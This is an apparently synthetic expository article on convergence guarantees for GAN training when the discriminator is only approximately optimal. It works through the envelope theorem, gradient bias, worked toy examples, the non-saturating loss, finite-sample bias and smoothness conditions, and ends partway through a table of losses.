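# Convergence guarantees for GAN training when the discriminator is only approximately optimal

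## The generator's objective and what a convergence guarantee promises

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a machine-learning system that produces new samples, most often images, resembling a collection of real ones. It consists of two neural networks, a generator that turns random noise into samples and a discriminator that scores real and generated samples on how real they look. Training adjusts the discriminator so that its scores separate the two kinds of sample better, then adjusts the generator so that the scores separate them worse, and repeats this thousands of times. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie et al., 2014) introduced the method.

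If the discriminator stayed optimal throughout training, the generator would be descending one fixed function, and ordinary optimisation theory would describe its progress. In practice the discriminator is only close to optimal, so the generator's updates carry a systematic error, and any convergence guarantee has to state how large that error may be.

### The game and its loss

A neural network's behaviour depends on its parameters, a long list of adjustable numbers. Let theta stand for the generator's parameters and phi for the discriminator's. The adversarial loss f(theta, phi) is a single number that the generator's training lowers and the discriminator's training raises. In the original GAN the discriminator outputs D(x), an estimate of the probability that sample x is real, and the loss is

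f(theta, phi) = E_data[log D(x)] + E_gen[log(1 - D(x))],

where E_data averages over real samples and E_gen over generated ones. Scoring real samples near 1 raises the first term, and scoring generated samples near 0 raises the second. The generator affects only the second. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), a recent textbook, still poses GAN training in this form, as a saddle-point problem: minimise over theta the maximum over phi.

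The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) treats a GAN as a game rather than an optimisation problem because each network's loss depends on parameters that its own training does not control. Gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the parameters a small step against the gradient (the vector of slopes), has well-understood guarantees on a single function. Those guarantees do not extend to descent in theta combined with ascent in phi, which can cycle or diverge when the step sizes are equal, as *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2020) points out.

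### The optimal discriminator and the objective Phi

The way back to an optimisation problem is to ask what the best discriminator would be for a fixed generator. Let p_data(x) and p_gen(x) be the probability densities of real and generated samples. At each point x, the value D(x) affects the loss only through

p_data(x) log D(x) + p_gen(x) log(1 - D(x)).

Setting the derivative in D(x) to zero gives the optimal discriminator, D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_gen(x)). D*(x) is 0.75 for an image three times as likely under the data as under the generator, and 0.5 where the two densities are equal.

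Substituting D* back into the loss gives a recognisable quantity. Let M be the half-and-half mixture (p_data + p_gen)/2, so that each denominator equals 2M. Taking the factor 2 out of each logarithm leaves

-log 4 + KL(p_data || M) + KL(p_gen || M).

Here KL(p || q) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average under p of log(p/q), which is zero only when p and q are equal. Half the sum of these two divergences is the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), so under an optimal discriminator the loss is -log 4 + 2 JSD. The loss reaches its minimum, about -1.39, only when the generator reproduces the data distribution exactly. It reaches its maximum, 0, when the two distributions do not overlap and the JSD is at its own maximum, log 2.

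The generator objective is the general version of this construction:

Phi(theta) = the maximum of f(theta, phi) over phi.

Phi equals the Jensen-Shannon expression only if some setting of phi can represent D*, and a network of fixed size cannot represent every function. Theoretical work commonly assumes that the network can represent D*, and *Assisting the Adversary to Improve GAN Training* (Munk, Harvey and Wood, 2020) makes this assumption explicitly. The assumption is needed to interpret Phi as a distance between distributions, but not for a convergence argument about Phi.

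Other losses have other objectives. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) replaces the probability with an unrestricted score from a network called a critic, and its Phi is a transport distance. For the original GAN, Goodfellow and colleagues noticed that log(1 - D) goes flat early in training, when the discriminator confidently rejects generated samples, and proposed that the generator maximize log D instead. A generator with this "non-saturating" loss no longer descends f. *Smoothness and Stability in GANs* (Chu, Minami and Fukumizu, 2020) lists a different divergence as the objective for this loss, so a guarantee for the Jensen-Shannon objective does not carry over to it.

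Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the generated distribution converges to the data distribution if the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and the updates act on p_gen directly. They did not train that way. Finishing the inner maximisation each time would cost too much and, on a finite dataset, overfit. Their algorithm takes k discriminator steps for each generator step, and their experiments used k = 1. Taking many discriminator steps per generator step is nested training. Two-time-scale training takes one step of each, with a larger step size for the discriminator. Either way some shortfall remains, the discriminator gap

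eps_D = Phi(theta) - f(theta, phi),

where phi is the setting that training has actually reached. Munk and colleagues describe the assumption that eps_D is zero as "essentially never true in practice".

### The envelope theorem

Descending Phi requires its gradient, and that looks awkward to compute, because a change in theta also shifts the best phi. The envelope theorem, of which Danskin's theorem is a close relative, removes the difficulty. If phi* maximises f(theta, phi) over phi, then

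grad Phi(theta) = the gradient of f(theta, phi*) in theta, with phi* held fixed.

The proof keeps phi* fixed while theta moves to a nearby theta'. Phi(theta') is the maximum of f(theta', phi) over all phi, so it is at least f(theta', phi*), and the two are equal when theta' = theta. Their difference therefore has a minimum of zero at theta, so if it is differentiable, its gradient there is zero.

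The theorem needs phi* to be an exact maximiser, f to be differentiable in theta at phi*, and Phi to be differentiable at theta. Milgrom and Segal (2002) showed in an economics paper, *Envelope Theorems for Arbitrary Choice Sets*, that the set of possible phi does not need to be convex or have any other structure. That generality suits neural networks. Munk and colleagues used the result to justify the usual generator update for GANs in general, a step they found the literature had largely taken for granted. They also stress that the theorem gives no estimate of the error when the discriminator is suboptimal.

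Differentiability of Phi is the condition most likely to fail, and it can fail when several discriminators tie for the maximum. Suppose theta has two components, t1 and t2, and there are only two discriminators, with losses t1 + 2 t2 and t1 - 2 t2. At the origin both losses are zero, so both discriminators are optimal. A gradient step of size eta on the first loss leads to t1 = -eta, t2 = -2 eta, where the second loss is 3 eta. Phi therefore increases from 0 to 3 eta, however small eta is.

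*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) identified this kind of failure in a related minimax problem, training classifiers on worst-case perturbed inputs. It gave a counterexample to a popular corollary of Danskin's theorem, showing that a step based on the gradient at one optimal perturbation can increase the worst-case loss at any learning rate. The right direction depends on all the optimal perturbations together, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains. Some ties between maximisers are harmless, such as those created by reordering a discriminator's hidden units, which changes phi but not D and so leaves the generator's gradient unchanged.

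The standard way to rule out harmful ties is to assume that f is mu-strongly concave in phi, meaning that it curves downwards at rate at least mu in every direction. Such a function has a single maximiser, and any phi with a small value gap is close to it. Lin and colleagues prove that if f is also smooth, Phi is differentiable and the envelope theorem gives its gradient. If f is concave in phi but not strongly concave, Phi can have kinks, so Lin and colleagues measure progress on a smoothed version of it, the Moreau envelope.

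### A toy GAN

A GAN with one parameter on each side makes all of this checkable by hand. The real data are numbers with mean a. The generator adds its parameter to noise z of mean zero, G(z) = theta + z. The critic multiplies its input by a single number, so its score for x is phi times x. The loss is the average score of generated samples minus the average score of real ones, with a penalty on large phi:

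f(theta, phi) = phi (theta - a) - (mu/2) phi^2, with mu > 0.

In this sign convention a high score marks a generated sample. The second derivative in phi is -mu, so f is mu-strongly concave. Setting the first derivative, theta - a - mu phi, to zero gives

phi* = (theta - a)/mu, and hence Phi(theta) = (theta - a)^2/(2 mu).

Differentiating Phi gives grad Phi = (theta - a)/mu, which is phi*. The derivative of f in theta with phi fixed is phi, so it equals grad Phi when phi = phi*, consistent with the envelope theorem.

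When a = 3, mu = 0.5 and theta = 5, the optimal critic has phi* = 4, and both Phi and its gradient equal 4. If training has brought the critic only to phi = 3, the loss is 3.75, the discriminator gap is 0.25, and the generator follows a gradient of 3 instead of the true gradient of 4.

### Bias, variance and stationary points

Training estimates the generator's gradient from a random batch of samples, and the estimate can have two kinds of error. The gradient bias b is the expected generator gradient minus grad Phi. The variance sigma squared is the expected squared distance of the sampled gradient from its own mean. Larger batches reduce the variance but not the bias. In the toy GAN, every generated sample gives the same gradient, phi, so sigma squared is zero and b = phi - phi*, which is -1 in the example above.

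Theorems about biased descent need a limit on b. A common form is the bias bound (m, zeta squared):

||b||^2 <= m ||grad Phi||^2 + zeta^2.

The m part shrinks as the generator approaches a stationary point, while the zeta part stays. A toy critic that always reaches 90 per cent of phi* has m = 0.01 and zeta = 0, and the generator still reaches theta = a, but more slowly. A critic that always overshoots phi* by 0.1 has m = 0 and zeta = 0.1, and the generator stops where phi = 0, although the true gradient there is -0.1. The size of this remaining gradient is the error floor, below which bias prevents any guarantee, however long training runs. *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients* (2020) shows the same for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the batch-based form of gradient descent, on smooth functions in general. With m below 1, SGD still finds a stationary point if zeta is zero,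 but reaches only a neighbourhood of one if zeta is above zero.

Not every author uses this bound. In *A Guide Through the Zoo of Biased SGD*, Demidovich, Sokolov and colleagues (2023) complain that each new paper on biased SGD makes its own assumptions, and they map how these relate. A reader judging a claimed guarantee for GANs needs to know which assumption it relies on.

Such a theorem guarantees an eps-stationary point of Phi, a theta at which ||grad Phi(theta)|| is at most eps. The main requirement is that Phi be L-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. If the gradient has no bias or noise, a gradient step of size 1/L lowers Phi by at least ||grad Phi||^2/(2L). If Phi also has a lower bound, the total decrease is finite, so after T steps at least one iterate has a squared gradient norm no greater than 2L (Phi(theta_0) - inf Phi)/T, where theta_0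 is the starting point and inf Phi is the greatest lower bound. Reaching accuracy eps therefore takes a number of steps proportional to L/eps^2. In the toy GAN, L is 1/mu, and a single step of size mu reaches theta = a exactly.

Chu and colleagues base their account of GAN stability on this kind of result. They call stationarity a rather weak notion of convergence, and it is weak in several ways.

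A stationary point need not be a minimum. Phi is generally nonconvex in theta, and Lin and colleagues note that finding its global minimum is NP-hard (no known method does it efficiently in every case). The 2014 convergence proof avoids this difficulty because the loss is convex in the distribution p_gen. The loss is generally not convex in the network parameters, where Goodfellow and colleagues expected multiple critical points. Barnett's *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) likewise finds no counterpart of the idealised guarantee for GANs with parametrised networks. If Phi also satisfies the Polyak-Lojasiewicz (PL) condition, which requires the squared gradient norm to be at least a positive constant times Phi(theta) - min Phi, then a small gradient implies a nearly optimal value. The toy GAN meets this condition with constant 2/mu, but it would need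 separate justification for a deep generator.

A small gradient also does not imply good samples. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example in which the real data lie on a vertical line segment in the plane and the generator produces a parallel segment at horizontal distance theta. The JSD is log 2 for every theta other than 0, the correct value, so every wrong theta is a stationary point of the Jensen-Shannon objective. The example is artificial, but the cause of this flatness is common. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, prove that the JSD is log 2 whenever the real and generated samples lie on lower-dimensional surfaces that do not align perfectly, even if those surfaces are arbitrarily close. They also froze a convolutional GAN after 1, 10 and 25 epochs of training and trained a new discriminator against it from scratch.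 The discriminator's accuracy reached 1, sometimes in fewer than 50 iterations. In this setting, a near-perfect discriminator accurately estimates a gradient that is close to zero.

The choice of critic can also hide errors. The toy critic compares only averages, so if the real data have mean a but twice the spread of z, Phi still reaches its global minimum of 0 at theta = a, even though the generated distribution is wrong.

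The parameters can also keep moving even as the gradient approaches zero. For example, gradient descent on log(1 + e^(-theta)), which is smooth and never negative, drives theta towards infinity. In their analysis of two-time-scale training, Lin and colleagues guarantee only that the run reaches an eps-stationary point at some step, and their algorithm returns a randomly chosen iterate from the run. This guarantee doesn't cover the last iterate, which practitioners usually keep, and the discriminator may still be changing substantially at that stage.

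### The steps of the argument

For GANs with a regularised transport loss, Sanjabi, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2018), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Training GANs with Regularized Optimal Transport*, proved that the objective is smooth, controlled the gradient error of an approximate discriminator, and concluded that SGD reaches approximate stationarity. How close it gets depends on the discriminator's accuracy as well as on the number of generator steps. With a training budget and an empirical check added, the argument runs as follows:

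1. Show that Phi is L-smooth and find a value for L.
2. Convert the discriminator gap eps_D into a bias bound (m, zeta squared).
3. Apply a theorem on biased gradient descent, which gives the number of generator steps and the error floor.
4. Set the discriminator's training budget so that the floor lies below the target eps.
5. Measure on the trained network whether the assumptions hold.

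## How an imperfect discriminator biases the generator's gradient

Bounding the bias in terms of the discriminator gap is hard because the gap is a shortfall in the value of the loss, while the bias is an error in its gradient. A tiny shortfall can accompany a large gradient error. More discriminator training removes only some of this error, depending on its source.

### Where the error comes from

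The simplest source of this bias is too little discriminator training. More steps of gradient ascent would have shrunk the toy critic's bias of -1 towards zero. In a real run, the generator changes after every few discriminator steps, and the optimal discriminator changes with it, so some of this error always remains.

The discriminator also learns from a finite set of real samples. Suppose the real mean in the toy GAN is 3 but the training set has mean 3.1. At theta = 5, with mu = 0.5, unlimited training on that set brings the critic to phi = (5 - 3.1)/0.5 = 3.8. The gap is only 0.01 and the bias is -0.2, but reducing either would require more data rather than more training. The generator therefore settles at 3.1 instead of 3.

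A network may also be too small to represent the best discriminator. Whether this counts as bias depends on how Phi is defined. If Phi is the maximum over all functions, a small network can never reach it. If Phi is the maximum over the network's own parameters phi, this shortfall disappears, but Phi is now a different objective. Such objectives belong to a family that Arjovsky and colleagues describe, the integral probability metrics. Each metric is defined by a set of critics, and the distance between two distributions is the largest difference in average score that a critic in the set achieves. The set of all functions with values between -1 and 1 gives the total variation distance, which jumps in the same way as the JSD. The set of 1-Lipschitz functions, whose score changes by at most the distance between two inputs, gives the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that samples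 must travel to turn one distribution into the other.

A network that can represent only some 1-Lipschitz functions therefore computes a lower bound on the Wasserstein distance. Bousquet, Gelly and colleagues (2017) point this out in *From optimal transport to generative modeling* and make the same remark about the original GAN and the JSD. A convergence guarantee for the lower bound is valid, but the bound can be near zero while the distance is large, as happened when the toy critic ignored the spread of the data.

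In the original Wasserstein GAN, an imperfect critic biased the generator's gradient. Arjovsky and colleagues kept the critic Lipschitz by clipping every weight to the range from -0.01 to 0.01, which they called a "clearly terrible way" to enforce the constraint. A narrow range can make gradients vanish in deep networks, and a wide one slows the critic's training. The paper also acknowledged that the critic's limited capacity makes it hard to know how close its estimate is to the true Wasserstein distance.

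The last source of bias is a generator loss that differs from the discriminator's, such as the non-saturating loss. With such a loss, the generator's gradient differs from grad Phi even when the discriminator is perfect.

### A small gap with a reversed gradient

Suppose all the real data is at 0 and the generator produces a single point theta, currently 1. As in the toy GAN, high scores mark generated samples, so the Wasserstein loss for a 1-Lipschitz critic c is c(theta) - c(0). The best critic is c*(x) = x. The loss under it is Phi(theta) = |theta|, which is 1 here, and its slope at the generated point is 1, so gradient descent moves theta left, towards the data.

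A critic that equals x up to 1 - r and then has slope -1 through the generated point at 1 is still 1-Lipschitz. Its score at 1 is (1 - r) - r = 1 - 2r, so the discriminator gap is 2r. But because its slope at 1 is -1, the generator moves right, away from the data. With r = 0.005, the critic attains 0.99 of a possible 1, a gap of 0.01, yet the gradient has the correct size but the wrong sign.

Shrinking r does not reduce the bias, which is -2 for every positive r. A bias bound with m below 1 therefore needs zeta squared above 3, while the true gradient never exceeds 1 in size. If training gave the critic the same shape after each generator step, with the bend always a distance r before the generated point, the gap would stay at 2r and theta would increase without limit.

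The toy critic trained on the unlucky sample also had a gap of 0.01, and it gave the generator a gradient of 3.8 when the true gradient was 4. The penalty (mu/2) phi^2 protects the toy GAN by forcing any critic with a small gap to be close to phi*. The bias bounds that rule out a reversed gradient rely on terms of this kind. The Lipschitz constraint limits how steep the critic can be, but not the direction in which it slopes.

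The bias in the example is large partly because the generator has only one output. Suppose instead that the generated samples are spread evenly from 1 to 1 + s. Reversing the critic's slope at the far end biases the gradient with the smallest gap, because the fewest samples lie beyond the bend there. Reversing it for the farthest fraction p of the samples lowers each of their scores by twice the sample's distance past the bend. This lowers the average score by s p^2 and biases the gradient by -2p. For s = 1, a gap of 0.01 allows p = 0.1, so the gradient is still 0.8. For s = 0.01, the same gap allows p = 1, which reverses the gradient completely.

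Spread among the generated samples protects the gradient only in the direction of the spread, though. In the parallel segments that Arjovsky and colleagues used to show that the JSD is flat, the generated samples cover a vertical segment but all share the same horizontal position. A critic that bends just before that position has a gap of 2r but reverses the gradient of every sample at once. The Wasserstein distance has a usable gradient here, but the generator receives it only if the critic's slope is correct.

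Bousquet and colleagues prove a general result of this kind in their Proposition 3. They compare two critics' gradients by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the directions agree and -1 when they are opposite. They show that there is a constant C > 0 such that, for any tolerance, some real and generated distributions have a 1-Lipschitz critic whose loss is within the tolerance of the optimum, but whose gradient at some generated point has a cosine below 1 - C with the correct gradient. Their sketched proof uses two real points and two generated ones. It alters an optimal critic only in a small neighbourhood of a generated point, where the Lipschitz constraint still allows the gradient to change direction.

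If the critic's second derivative is at most H in size, then turning its slope from 1 to -1 in the one-point example takes a distance of 2/H and lowers the critic's objective by 2/H. A critic with an optimality gap below 2/H therefore cannot fully reverse its slope. Bousquet and colleagues show that smoothness is not enough to prevent wrong gradients once the distributions can vary with the tolerance. They place two generated points very close together, off the line between the two real points, so that the ideal critic has roughly opposite slopes at them. A smooth critic cannot turn in so short a distance, so even the best one gives a wrong direction somewhere. More training cannot fix this error, because it comes from restricting the critic to smooth functions.

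Another construction, for H-smooth critics, is less worrying. With the two generated points on the line between the real ones, the best smooth critic has exactly opposite slopes at them, and shifting that critic sideways by a tiny distance d flips one of the slopes while hardly changing the loss. The shift changes each slope by at most H d, so a slope that flips must already have been close to zero. The resulting error is therefore small, and a bias bound can cover it because such a bound depends only on the error's size.

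Arjovsky and colleagues argued for training a Wasserstein critic to optimality because more training makes its gradient more reliable, but their theorem on the gradient covers only an exactly optimal critic. Proposition 3 shows that a nearly optimal loss does not guarantee a nearly correct gradient. Sanjabi and colleagues cite this result as their reason for adding a regulariser to the transport problem before trying to control the error.

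### A more accurate gradient that is useless

The original GAN loss has a different problem. The JSD is constant when real and generated samples do not overlap, so grad Phi is zero, and a better discriminator brings the generator's gradient closer to zero.

Arjovsky and Bottou show that if the real and generated samples lie in two closed, bounded sets a distance d apart, there is a smooth discriminator D* that equals 1 within d/3 of the real set and 0 within d/3 of the generated set. D* is perfect because it maximizes the discriminator's objective, with a value of 0. It is also constant around every sample, so its gradient there is zero. They extend the construction to samples on lower-dimensional surfaces that cross without aligning perfectly. The crossing has zero probability under both distributions, so D* is still perfect and flat around almost every sample.

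They then bound the gradient that the generator gets from a discriminator D near D*. Near means near in slope as well as in score: at every x, the difference |D - D*| plus the size of the difference in slope is less than delta. Let J(z) be the matrix of derivatives of the generated sample G(z) with respect to theta, and suppose the average of ||J(z)||^2 is at most M^2. Then

|| gradient in theta of E_z[log(1 - D(G(z)))] || < M delta/(1 - delta).

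At a generated sample, D* and its gradient are both zero, so D is below delta and its gradient has norm below delta. By the chain rule, the gradient of log(1 - D(G(z))) with respect to theta is, up to sign, the gradient of D times J(z), divided by 1 - D. The numerator has norm below delta ||J(z)||, and the denominator is above 1 - delta. The squared norm of an average is at most the average of the squared norms (Jensen's inequality), so averaging over z gives the bound M delta / (1 - delta). With M = 10 and delta = 0.01, the norm of the generator's gradient is below about 0.101.

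If the samples stay separable when theta changes slightly, Phi is constant around theta, so the true gradient is zero and any gradient the generator receives is bias. The theorem then gives a bias bound with m = 0 and zeta = M delta/(1 - delta), which goes to zero as the discriminator improves. Because the true gradient is already zero, a guarantee of reaching a stationary point is met before training begins.

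Any useful direction the generator gets from a half-trained discriminator is therefore an error relative to the gradient of Phi. Stopping the discriminator's training early to keep the gradient from vanishing relies on that error, and a theorem about descending Phi cannot explain why it helps. Arjovsky and Bottou conclude that the discriminator's updates will either be inaccurate or vanish, which leaves the user to judge how much to train it. Their experiments on a convolutional GAN agree with the bound.

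To fix this, Arjovsky and Bottou propose adding noise to the discriminator's inputs. Gaussian noise spreads both distributions over the whole space, so they overlap and the optimal discriminator is no longer flat. They prove that if the generator's gradient also passes through noisy samples, it equals the gradient of twice the JSD between the two noisy distributions. Adding noise changes the objective, which now compares blurred versions of the data and the generator's output. They also prove that the Wasserstein distance between the original distributions is at most 2 sqrt(V) + 2C sqrt(JSD of the noisy distributions), where V is the variance of the noise and C is the diameter of a ball that contains the noisy samples. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so it meets the condition on C only approximately.

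### The non-saturating loss

The non-saturating loss, -log D, keeps the generator's gradient from vanishing. For a single sample, its gradient points in the same direction as that of log(1 - D) and differs by a factor:

gradient of -log D = ((1 - D)/D) times the gradient of log(1 - D).

The factor (1 - D)/D is 1 where D = 0.5 and 99 where D = 0.01, on a sample the discriminator confidently rejects. Under the optimal discriminator D*, this factor equals p_gen/p_data, so the loss puts the most weight on samples that are much more likely under the generator than under the data.

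Arjovsky and Bottou work out which objective this corresponds to when both distributions have densities. Write -log D as -log(D/(1 - D)) - log(1 - D). Under D*, the ratio D/(1 - D) is p_data/p_gen, and averaging the first term over generated samples gives the gradient of KL(p_gen || p_data). The second term is the original generator loss with its sign changed, which gives minus the gradient of 2 JSD. The generator therefore follows

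grad [KL(p_gen || p_data) - 2 JSD].

The minus sign means that the JSD term pushes the two distributions apart, which Arjovsky and Bottou regard as a fault in the update. The KL term penalizes the generator very heavily for samples that look fake, but very little for failing to produce some kinds of real sample. They think this explains why GANs often produce good-looking samples with little variety.

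Relative to the Jensen-Shannon objective, the bias is grad [KL(p_gen || p_data) - 4 JSD], and training the discriminator further does not remove it. The bias shrinks as p_gen approaches p_data, because D* is then close to 0.5 everywhere, the factor is close to 1, and the two losses give almost the same gradient. Early in training, the two gradients can be very different.

When the distributions lie on thin surfaces that do not align, the KL divergence is infinite and the formula is undefined, so Arjovsky and Bottou analyse that case separately. They assume that the errors in D and in its slope, relative to the perfect discriminator D*, are Gaussian noise, independent of each other and across points x. Since D* and its slope are zero at generated samples, each gradient is a Gaussian slope error divided by a Gaussian score error. However small the noise is, this ratio has a Cauchy distribution,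 which has infinite variance. Averages of independent Cauchy variables are also Cauchy, so a larger batch does not help.

The original generator loss divides the discriminator's slope by 1 - D, which is about 1 at a rejected sample. The non-saturating loss divides it by D, which is about 0 there, so it magnifies errors in the slope. At a sample with D = 0.0001, a slope error of 0.001 becomes an error of 10 in the gradient of the non-saturating loss, compared with about 0.001 for the original loss.

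The theorem's assumptions are unrealistic. Arjovsky and Bottou admit that independence between the score error and the slope error is too strong an assumption, and a differentiable network cannot have unrelated errors at neighbouring points. Gaussian errors around zero would also make D negative half the time, leaving log D undefined. The theorem therefore does not show that real gradients have infinite variance, but it does make a large and growing variance plausible. In their experiments, gradients grew larger and noisier as the discriminator approached optimality. A guarantee for the non-saturating loss must account for the variance sigma squared as well as the bias, and standard theorems assume that sigma squared is finite. Clipping the updates would make the variance finite, but under the theorem's symmetric noise the average clipped update is zero, so it gives the generator no direction.

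### Bias from finite samples

A critic that is optimal on a batch of m real samples measures the distance to that batch rather than to the data. The errors from different batches average out for the toy critic, because the gradient depends linearly on the sample mean, but they generally don't for the Wasserstein distance.

Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues (2017), in *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients*, prove this with a coin. The data are 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise, and the model outputs 1 with probability theta. The Wasserstein distance between the two is |theta - q|, whose gradient is 1 when theta is above q and -1 when it is below. Replace the data by m tosses, of which a fraction q_m came up 1. The gradient now depends on whether theta is above or below q_m, and its average over batches is

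2 Pr(q_m < theta) - 1.

With one toss per batch, q_m is either 0 or 1, and the average gradient is 1 - 2q for every theta strictly between 0 and 1. If q = 0.6, the average gradient is -0.2 throughout that range, so stochastic gradient descent drives theta to 1 and the model always produces heads. In general, descent settles at the median of q_m, while the correct value is its mean. With q = 0.6 and six tosses per batch, the median is 2/3. With q = 0.9 and five tosses, it is 1, so the model becomes deterministic even though the target is random.

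Bellemare and colleagues prove that, for a fixed pair of coins, the sample gradient converges to the true gradient as the batch size m grows. But no single batch size makes the bias small for every pair. For each m, they exhibit a pair, with q = (m - 1)/m, for which the bias is at least 2/e^2, about 0.27. For a fair coin, the bias is at least 1/6 whenever theta exceeds 1/2 by less than 1/sqrt(8m), so the region of large bias around the target shrinks as m grows but never disappears.

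Their remedy is the Cramér distance, the integral over x of (F_P(x) - F_Q(x))^2, where F_P and F_Q are the cumulative distribution functions of the data and the model. Like the Wasserstein distance, it is sensitive to how far apart outcomes are, but its sample gradients are unbiased. This is because the sampled version of F_P(x) is correct on average, so substituting it for F_P(x) adds only its variance to the expected square, and that variance does not depend on theta. For the coin, the distance is (theta - q)^2 and the sample gradient is 2(theta - q_m), which averages to 2(theta - q). In several dimensions they use the energy distance, which is built from average distances between pairs of samples and equals twice the Cramér distance in one dimension.

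Bellemare et al. (2017) found that networks predicting a song's release year did markedly worse when trained on the sampled Wasserstein loss than on the Cramér loss. They also built a Cramér GAN and compared it with a Wasserstein GAN on completing the right half of a face from the left. The Wasserstein model's completions hardly varied, while the Cramér model's had different hairstyles and backgrounds. They suggested that the bias towards deterministic solutions was the cause, but the two GANs also had different critics, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of that bias.

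The energy distance between raw images is a poor guide to whether they look alike, so the Cramér GAN first passes every image through a learned network h with 256 outputs. It trains h to maximize the distance between real and generated samples, so the generator's objective again contains a maximum over a network. Bellemare and colleagues designed this loss to work with imperfect critics, but they found that extra critic updates improved the Cramér GAN too.

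Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018) studied GANs that use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), an integral probability metric whose critics come from a space of functions defined by a kernel, a measure of similarity between two samples. With a fixed kernel, the best critic has a formula and needs no training, but an MMD GAN learns the kernel with a network, for the same reason that the Cramér GAN learns h. Bińkowski and colleagues showed that the gradient estimators of both Wasserstein and MMD GANs are unbiased for any batch size while the critic is fixed, and that learning the critic from samples biases the generator's gradient. They also identified the kernel that corresponds to the Cramér GAN's energy distance, so that GAN's gradient is likewise unbiased for a fixed h and biased when h is learned.

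The value of the loss shows most easily why learning from samples has this effect. The loss of any fixed critic on a batch is correct on average, but training picks the critic that does best on that batch, so the maximum is on average at least as high as the true Phi. On fresh samples, the same critic scores on average no higher than Phi, since Phi is the maximum. The loss on the training batch is therefore too optimistic a guide to the discriminator gap, and the loss on held-out data is a safer one. Neither loss measures the critic's slope at the generated samples, which is what the generator uses. Arbel, Bińkowski and colleagues (2018) went on to constrain that slope directly in *On gradient regularizers for MMD GANs*. They showed that controlling the critic's gradient is vital to a sensible loss, and derived a way to enforce exact constraints on it that makes the resulting loss provably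 continuous.

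## Checking that the generator's objective is smooth

The convergence argument needs Phi to be L-smooth because of one inequality, which then holds for any two points theta and theta':

Phi(theta') <= Phi(theta) + <grad Phi(theta), theta' - theta> + (L/2) ||theta' - theta||^2.

The first two terms on the right give a linear estimate of Phi(theta') around theta, and the last term bounds the error of that estimate. A gradient step of size eta therefore lowers Phi by at least eta (1 - L eta/2) ||grad Phi||^2. This amount is positive for any eta below 2/L and largest at eta = 1/L. If no finite L exists, no step size guarantees a decrease.

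The one-point Wasserstein GAN has a non-smooth objective, Phi(theta) = |theta|, whose slope jumps from -1 to 1 at zero. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent moves theta from 0.03 to -0.07, then back to 0.03, and repeats this cycle forever. A smaller step makes the jumps shorter, but the gradient norm stays at 1 unless theta lands exactly on zero.

### Splitting L between the discriminator and the generator

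Chu and colleagues derive L from separate conditions on the two networks. Let p be the generator's distribution and let c_p(x) be the optimal critic for p, the function whose average over generated samples the generator lowers. For the Wasserstein loss, c_p is the best 1-Lipschitz critic. For the original GAN loss, it is log(1 - D*(x)). The discriminator conditions must hold for every p:

- D1: the slope of c_p is at most alpha in size.
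- D2: between two inputs, the slope of c_p changes by at most beta_1 times the distance between them.
- D3: at a fixed input, the slope of c_p changes by at most beta_2 times the Wasserstein distance between the old and the new p.

The generator conditions concern the sample G(z) and the matrix J(z) of its derivatives with respect to theta:

- G1: when theta moves, G(z) moves on average at most A times as far.
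- G2: when theta moves, J(z) changes on average by at most B times the distance moved.

Their Theorem 1 states that if the loss is convex in p and all five conditions hold, then Phi is L-smooth with

L = alpha B + A^2 (beta_1 + beta_2).

The constant alpha limits the size of the critic's gradient with respect to a sample, beta_1 limits how fast that gradient changes as the sample moves, and beta_2 limits how fast it changes as the generator changes. A measures how sensitive the samples are to theta, and B measures how curved the generator is.

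By the envelope theorem, grad Phi is the average over z of the critic's slope at G(z) multiplied by J(z). Moving from theta_1 to theta_2 changes J(z), the critic and the sample G(z), and the proof bounds the effect of each change separately. Per unit of distance between theta_1 and theta_2, changing J(z) alone changes the gradient by at most alpha B. Changing the critic alone changes it by at most A^2 beta_2, because pairing the old and new samples that share the same z is one way of transporting the old distribution to the new one, so the Wasserstein distance between them is at most A times the distance from theta_1 to theta_2. Moving the sample under a fixed critic changes the gradient by at most A^2 beta_1.

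This last term needs a slightly stronger version of G1 than the theorem states, because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on z, and the average of a product can exceed the product of the averages. For example, suppose G(z) = w(z) theta, where w is 10 for a tenth of the noise inputs and 0 for the rest, and the critic is always x^2/2. Then A = 1, beta_1 = 1, and both B and beta_2 are zero, so the formula gives L = 1. But Phi is 5 theta^2, whose slope changes at rate 10. Measuring A as a root mean square instead of a mean repairs the proof and gives the correct value here.

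The toy GAN from the first section is a good test of the formula. Its optimal critic has the same slope everywhere, (m - a)/mu, where m is the mean of the generated samples, so beta_1 = 0. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is at least the distance between their means, so beta_2 = 1/mu. The generator adds theta to the noise, so A = 1 and B = 0. The formula then gives L = 1/mu, which is the exact value.

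Deep generators are harder to analyze. Even a generator with two layers of one weight each, G(z) = t1 t2 z, has no finite A, because changing t1 moves the sample by an amount proportional to t2, and t2 can be arbitrarily large. A finite L therefore requires a limit on the weights or a proof that they stay bounded during training. Chu and colleagues leave the analysis of practical generator architectures to future work. Their theorem also assumes that the discriminator network can represent the optimal critic.

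### Which losses meet the conditions

Chu and colleagues checked five losses against the discriminator conditions. The smooth-critic loss is the integral probability metric over all 1-smooth functions, and the squared MMD uses a fixed Gaussian kernel.

| Loss | D1 | D2 | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (minimax) GAN | no | no | no |
| Non-saturating GAN | no | no | no |
| Wasserstein GAN | yes | no | left open |
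| Smooth-critic metric | no | yes | left open |
| Squared MMD | yes, with a caveat | yes | yes |

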